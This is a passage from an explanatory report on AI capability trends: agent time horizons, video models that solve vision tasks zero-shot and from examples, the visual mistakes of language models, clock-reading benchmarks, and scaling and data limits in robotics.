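This success may not carry over to longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 software tasks without assuming that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. If computer use has a similar range in which difficulty barely rises with length, its agents were moving through that range in 2026.

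OSWorld's tasks are too short to test METR's suggestion that lagging fields might reach horizons of days or weeks within five years. A successor, OSWorld 2.0, gives agents more to do. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with credit for partly completed tasks, but at 41.7% when every checkpoint must pass. Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for that run, so the result is not directly comparable with others. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit and took about 40 minutes per task. The agent's working time cannot be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long people need for the same tasks.

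## Forecasting vision and robotics from the history of language models

In 2015 researchers looked at progress in vision to guess what would happen in language, and ten years later they do the reverse. A single language model now translates, summarises and answers questions when instructed in ordinary words, while much of computer vision still relies on a separate network for each task. Some researchers at Google DeepMind expect vision to follow the same path, with video-generating models playing the role that language models played. Many roboticists hope for something similar in robots that handle objects.

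### Solving visual tasks by generating video

A generative video model learns from huge numbers of clips to produce plausible video, much as a language model learns to produce plausible text. The user supplies a first frame and a written instruction, and the model generates what follows. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 ordinary vision tasks in this form. To find the edges in a photograph, for instance, they asked for a video in which the edges become black outlines and the objects fade away, then compared the frames with the right answer. "Zero-shot" means the model got no examples and no fine-tuning for the task.

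The study covers 18,384 videos. For each of 62 tasks, from sharpening blurred pictures to rolling a burrito, the team generated 12 videos and judged by eye how many succeeded. They took even one success as a sign that the model had the ability, which is a lenient standard. Seven further tests had numerical scores: edge detection, segmentation (separating the objects in a picture), extracting objects, editing images, mazes, symmetry and visual analogies.

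Veo 3 did far better than Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier. Given ten attempts at each maze on a 5-by-5 grid, Veo 3 solved 78% and Veo 2 solved 14%. Asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 2 got the number right about as often as chance, while Veo 3 reached 93% with ten attempts. On analogies, which required applying the change between two objects to a third, Veo 3 managed changes of colour and size but did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations.

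Specialised systems still scored higher than Veo 3. In edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised network. Some of that gap may come from the human annotations, because Veo 3 also traced leaves and tyre treads that the annotators had not outlined. In segmentation, it scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana but below a specialised system, although the test used easy pictures with one to three large objects.

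Many of these scores count the best of ten attempts, and some also count the best frame in each video, which nobody can pick without knowing the answer. If all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success in one attempt, p, would follow from

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.78

which gives p = 14%. The true single-attempt rate is higher if some mazes are easier than others, but a score of 78% in ten attempts can hide a low success rate in one.

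The wording of the prompt mattered too. On the symmetry task, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. Asking for a green background instead of a white one raised the segmentation score from 0.66 to 0.74, possibly because green screens are common in video. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what the model can do. This is a fair claim about ability, but someone who doesn't know the best prompt will get a lower score.

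Google's service also rewrites each prompt with a language model, which may contribute more to a solved Sudoku than the video model does. The team checked this for the main reasoning tasks and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture alone.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

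Fourteen months later, a Google DeepMind team with three of the same members published a sequel. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, match the recent history of vision to OpenAI's first three GPT models:

| Step | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a model, then fine-tune it for each task | GPT-1 (2018) | Image and video generators fine-tuned into leading vision systems |
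| Give the model only a written instruction | GPT-2 (2019) | Veo 3 and similar models |
| Put worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 (2020) | Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 |

The last step is in-context learning, in which the model learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. This is useful in vision because many tasks are hard to describe in words. A single picture can show which colour stands for which direction, or where to draw the joints of a body.

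To test a task that the models could not have met in training, Hochlehnert and colleagues invented a way of scrambling colours. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b between 0 and 255, the new values are

new red = 255 − b

new green = g

new blue = (r + 128) mod 256

In one test, Google's Omni 1.1 had to change the pixels of a picture by a rule that turns the values 200, 100 and 50 into 205, 100 and 72. The prompt described the rule in full, but without examples the model did no better than if it had returned the picture unchanged. One example lowered the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts tested on still images, and four examples lowered it further in 28.

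Examples after the first reduced the error slowly. In the main experiment, which used up to ten examples, doubling the number of examples cut the error by 5.9%. At that rate, halving the error would take more than 2,000 times as many examples. A single finished picture, without the original beside it, helped nearly as much as a complete pair. This suggests that the first example helped more by showing what kind of output was wanted than by demonstrating the rule.

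Hochlehnert and colleagues then tried Omni 1.1 and its competitor Seedance 2.5 on eight tasks, with up to five examples:

| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Surface normals | Colour each surface by the direction it faces | Large drop in error after one, smaller drops later |
| Depth | Colour each point by its distance | Small drop |
| Pose | Mark 12 joints on a moving person | Large drop after one, smaller drops later |
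| Segmentation | Follow marked objects through a video | Large drop (only one example tried) |
| Mazes | Walk a person through a hedge maze | Gradual gain for Omni; Seedance got worse again with more |
| Physics | Show which of three containers a ball rolls into | Best with two or three |
| Visual puzzles | Solve 50 kinds of reasoning task | Little change |
| Cell patterns | Apply a rule to a grid seven times | Gradual gain for Omni; Seedance did best with one |

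More examples sometimes hurt performance because the models mixed up scenery or movements from different examples. In the maze and physics tasks, the examples also shared one video frame with the question, so each extra example left fewer pixels for the maze or ball. Language models can also improve with a few examples and get worse with many.

The video models are still much worse than specialised systems at estimating surface normals. Part of their error comes from using the wrong colours for the right directions, so the team also calculated a score that corrects for any consistent mismatch. On that score, Omni's average error fell from 55° without examples to 47° with one and 46° with five, while Seedance's fell from 61° to 49°. An unedited video has an error of 57° on the same score, and specialised systems achieve 13° to 25° on comparable tests. The examples helped, but even the best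 results were closer to leaving the video unedited than to the specialised systems.

### What the experiments leave open

Both studies measured what existing models can do. Separately, Wiedemer and colleagues forecast that general video models will replace most specialised vision systems, as general language models did in their field, if they become cheap and reliable enough. They argue that both kinds of model are trained in the same way, by learning to generate data from huge amounts of web material, and that the jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 shows rapid progress. They also point out that GPT-3 did worse than fine-tuned models on many tasks in 2020, but general models still took over.

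The GPT-3 comparison is a good reason not to dismiss video models because they trail today. It is weak evidence that they will take the lead, because approaches that never catch up also start behind. Two versions of Veo are too few to establish a trend, just as two ImageNet contests were too few to show how far ahead of schedule AlexNet was.

The three steps fit the history less neatly than the table suggests. Vision researchers were fine-tuning networks trained on ImageNet for years before GPT-1, and in 2018 Sebastian Ruder presented pretraining as language catching up with vision. At the first step, therefore, language followed vision. However, the analogy passed one small test. A reader of the 2025 paper could have used it to predict that learning from examples would come next, and by November 2026 two companies' models could do it.

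Even if vision follows the same steps as language, their order does not show when each will happen. On the MMLU exam, language models took 39 months to go from GPT-3's first score to the estimated expert level. At that pace from November 2026, vision would reach a comparable point in early 2030, but neither study indicates that it will move at the same speed. Cost could also delay a switch from specialised systems to video models. Omni 1.1 costs about $10 per minute of generated video and Seedance 2.5 more than $40, and capable specialised systems already exist for many of the same tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues expect prices to fall, but this too is extrapolated from language models, whose price at a given level of performance has been dropping by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

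### Visual mistakes in language models

Leading language models, like video generators, are candidates for a general vision system. They also take in images, and millions of people already use them to read charts, screens and photographs. Tests from late 2026 show that these models are less reliable at perceiving images than at calculating.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a stricter score requires a model to answer all four correctly four times in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that score.

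A language model that sorted the wrong answers by cause attributed 73% of them to visual perception, and a second model attributed 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Some of this concentration is expected because 58% of the questions came with an image, but the error rate was also about twice as high on those questions as on questions without images.

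Extra reasoning helped surprisingly little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Step-by-step reasoning had led to one of the largest surprises in language, the 2022 jump in scores on the MATH test. Expecting it to help vision as much would be too optimistic, at least while models reason mostly in words, because thinking longer won't correct an error such as miscounting the objects in a picture.

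But Humanity's First Exam also exaggerates the weakness, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. On the original question of each group, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, while the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% across all variants. People and models differ more in the kinds of questions they get wrong than in how many. In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on visual questions (84%) and worst on mathematical ones (76%). On the final set, the models did worst on visual questions (83%) and best on mathematical ones (98%).

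Visual scores are also rising fast. GPT-6 Astra passed the strict test on 73.9% of the visual groups and GPT-6.2 Astra passed it on 90.2%, a 62% drop in failures. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test's construction affects its scores. Three people had to answer each of its 2,876 questions correctly, and the team then removed questions that models already solved. GPT-6 Astra had the best score of the eight models tested, 65.6% with three tries per question, compared with 96.8% on a single try at Humanity's First Exam. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting. After this kind of filtering, a low score shows that models still fail some easy visual questions, but it is weak evidence of how common such questions are in everyday use.

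Inspecting an image more closely does not reliably improve accuracy either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on questions about scientific images and lets them run code and inspect parts of a picture. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 3.6 times as many tools per question as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same, 60% against 59%. The best model reached 64%.

Models have done much better on some other visual tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model is given about 20 photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. Gemini 4 Carbon matched the human score of 0.586, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. People evidently find this task hard too, so models may reach human level sooner on difficult visual tasks than on simple counting.

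### Reading a clock

Reading analog clocks is the task with the clearest record of change over time. Alek Safar's ClockBench, launched in September 2025, consists of 180 clock faces. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that in the first results, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly and the best of eleven models read 13.3%. When they misread a clock, people were typically off by three minutes and the best model by an hour.

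In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI used ClockBench, a test of reading clocks, as an example of AI's uneven ability. Google's Gemini Deep Think had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the top model on ClockBench, GPT-5.4, read only about half the clocks correctly. By September 2026, according to Illingworth, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people.

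The error fell from 86.7% to 33.3% in a year, a relative reduction of 62%. This is well above Manning's threshold and larger than the reduction in any single year of the ImageNet contest. The two error rates are not perfectly comparable because Safar expanded the benchmark in the meantime. Contamination is unlikely to explain the drop, since The Decoder reports that the full dataset is private. If the error kept shrinking at this pace, models would match people in early 2028.

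It is less clear whether the gain in clock reading reflects progress in vision generally. Illingworth attributes the gain to the ease of producing training data, since a program can draw any number of clocks and label each with the right time. SQuAD had a similar effect on question answering in 2016 by supplying labelled questions. Rapid progress on clocks may therefore reflect developers' attention to one narrow visual skill, while untested skills stay weak.

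### Scaling laws for robots

A robot has to see, decide and move, and its mistakes can break things. Engineers traditionally programmed each robot for one job. The newer approach uses a large network called a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers often start from a model pretrained on text and pictures from the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work.

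Researchers hope neural networks that control robots will improve with scale as language models did. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, network size or computing power and reported how often the robot succeeded. It fitted a power law to each experiment. Performance improved with all three, and notably faster than in language.

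Earlier measurements that they collected show how wide the range is:

| What grows | Exponent | Growth needed to halve the error or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of objects and rooms in robot training | 0.45 to 0.84 | 2 to 5 times |
| Computing power for game-like agents and simulated worlds | 0.03 to 0.31 | 9 times to 10 billion times |
| Text for a language model | 0.076 | 9,000 times |

If the first row held everywhere, robots would need only modest amounts of new data. But the text exponent comes from a formula without a floor (a minimum error that more data cannot reduce). A similar gap between text and images mostly disappeared once later studies included a floor, and the gap between text and robots may shrink in the same way.

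The evidence for robots is also limited. Only 13% of the papers contained a scaling experiment. The 147 usable curves for data came from 20 papers, and the 43 for network size came from 11. Sartor and Thompson accepted any experiment with at least three data points, but their formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through three points exactly. A fit to three points can't show whether the curve is a power law, let alone how it would continue with a thousand times more data. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a scaling experiment when more data helped.

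Stanford HAI reports that success on RLBench, where a simulated robot arm carries out 18 tasks, rose from about 50% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025. The failure rate fell by an average of 40% a year, slightly faster than the one-third annual fall in errors in the ImageNet contest.

### The shortage of robot data

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but nothing similar exists for robots. Much of their training data comes from people steering robots by remote control, so one robot can produce at most 24 hours of it a day, as Sartor and Thompson note. The recordings also come from many types of robot, and a movement that suits one arm may be useless for another.

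Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the difference between that and the available robot data a 100,000-year gap. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would read 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night would need ten years to record 100,000 years of data.

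The estimate is a vivid comparison, but not a measure of how much data robots need. An hour of reading and an hour of folding towels contain different kinds of information, and there is no known way to convert between them. Pretraining also produced its first large gains in language with far less text than today's models use. At the same reading speed, BERT's 3.3 billion words would take 25 years, and the Wikipedia text behind ULMFiT less than ten months. A hundred robots working six hours a day would record 25 years of activity in one year. If robotics needs only a BERT-sized collection for its first sudden improvement, money could close the gap. Repeating the same few tasks would not be enough, though, because in one of the studies that Sartor and Thompson review, the variety of objects and surroundings mattered more than the number of demonstrations.

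Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering. Engineers can make robots reliable enough to be useful, and those robots can then collect data as they work. Others hope to overcome the data shortage with simulation, which produces as much data as the available computers allow. Networks trained this way often struggle with real objects, a problem known as the sim-to-real gap.

Video models might supply some of what is missing, since they have learned a good deal about how objects behave. Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo 3 to generate convincing videos of hands manipulating objects. But they did not connect it to a robot, and it failed when they asked it to show how to fold laundry.

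### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, raised a different objection in a 2025 essay about humanoid robots. Several companies hope that robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, but Brooks argued that touch is central to dexterity and that video does not record it. He also argued that deep learning succeeded with speech, images and language only after engineers had developed a good way of preparing each kind of input, not simply by feeding raw data to a large network. He said they have no comparable tradition for touch.

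The history of speech recognition supports him, since the deep networks of 2011 received a condensed representation of sound that speech researchers had refined over many years, rather than raw sound. The evidence from images is more mixed, because AlexNet used no hand-designed features, but its sliding filters were designed to suit pictures. Language models receive text already divided into tokens.

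Later developments weaken the objection somewhat, because the transformer also suits images and video. If designs keep becoming more general, touch may need less special preparation than vision and hearing did. But a general design still needs recordings to learn from, and sensors that capture what a fingertip feels are not yet cheap and widespread, as cameras and microphones were long before deep learning.

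The scaling results do not settle the dispute. Most of the experiments in Sartor and Thompson's survey involve a single arm that picks things up and puts them down. A robot can do much of this by sight, so its improvement with more data is little evidence about tasks that rely on touch, such as buttoning a shirt or finding a key in a pocket.

### Success at household tasks

Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks, compared with 89.4% in simulation. A home differs from a simulated table in lighting, clutter and variety of objects, and any of these could cause a robot to fail.

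The length of the tasks may explain another part of the difference. Suppose a robot succeeds at each separate step 89.4% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It would then complete a chore of 19 steps only 12% of the time:

0.894^19 = 0.12

This is only an illustration, because the actual tasks vary in length and good robots can sometimes try again. But it shows that a low success rate at household chores doesn't necessarily mean robots are bad at every part of them. If the same robot improved to 99% per step, it would complete 83% of such chores. Progress in homes could therefore look slow for years and then speed up, even if reliability at single steps improved steadily.
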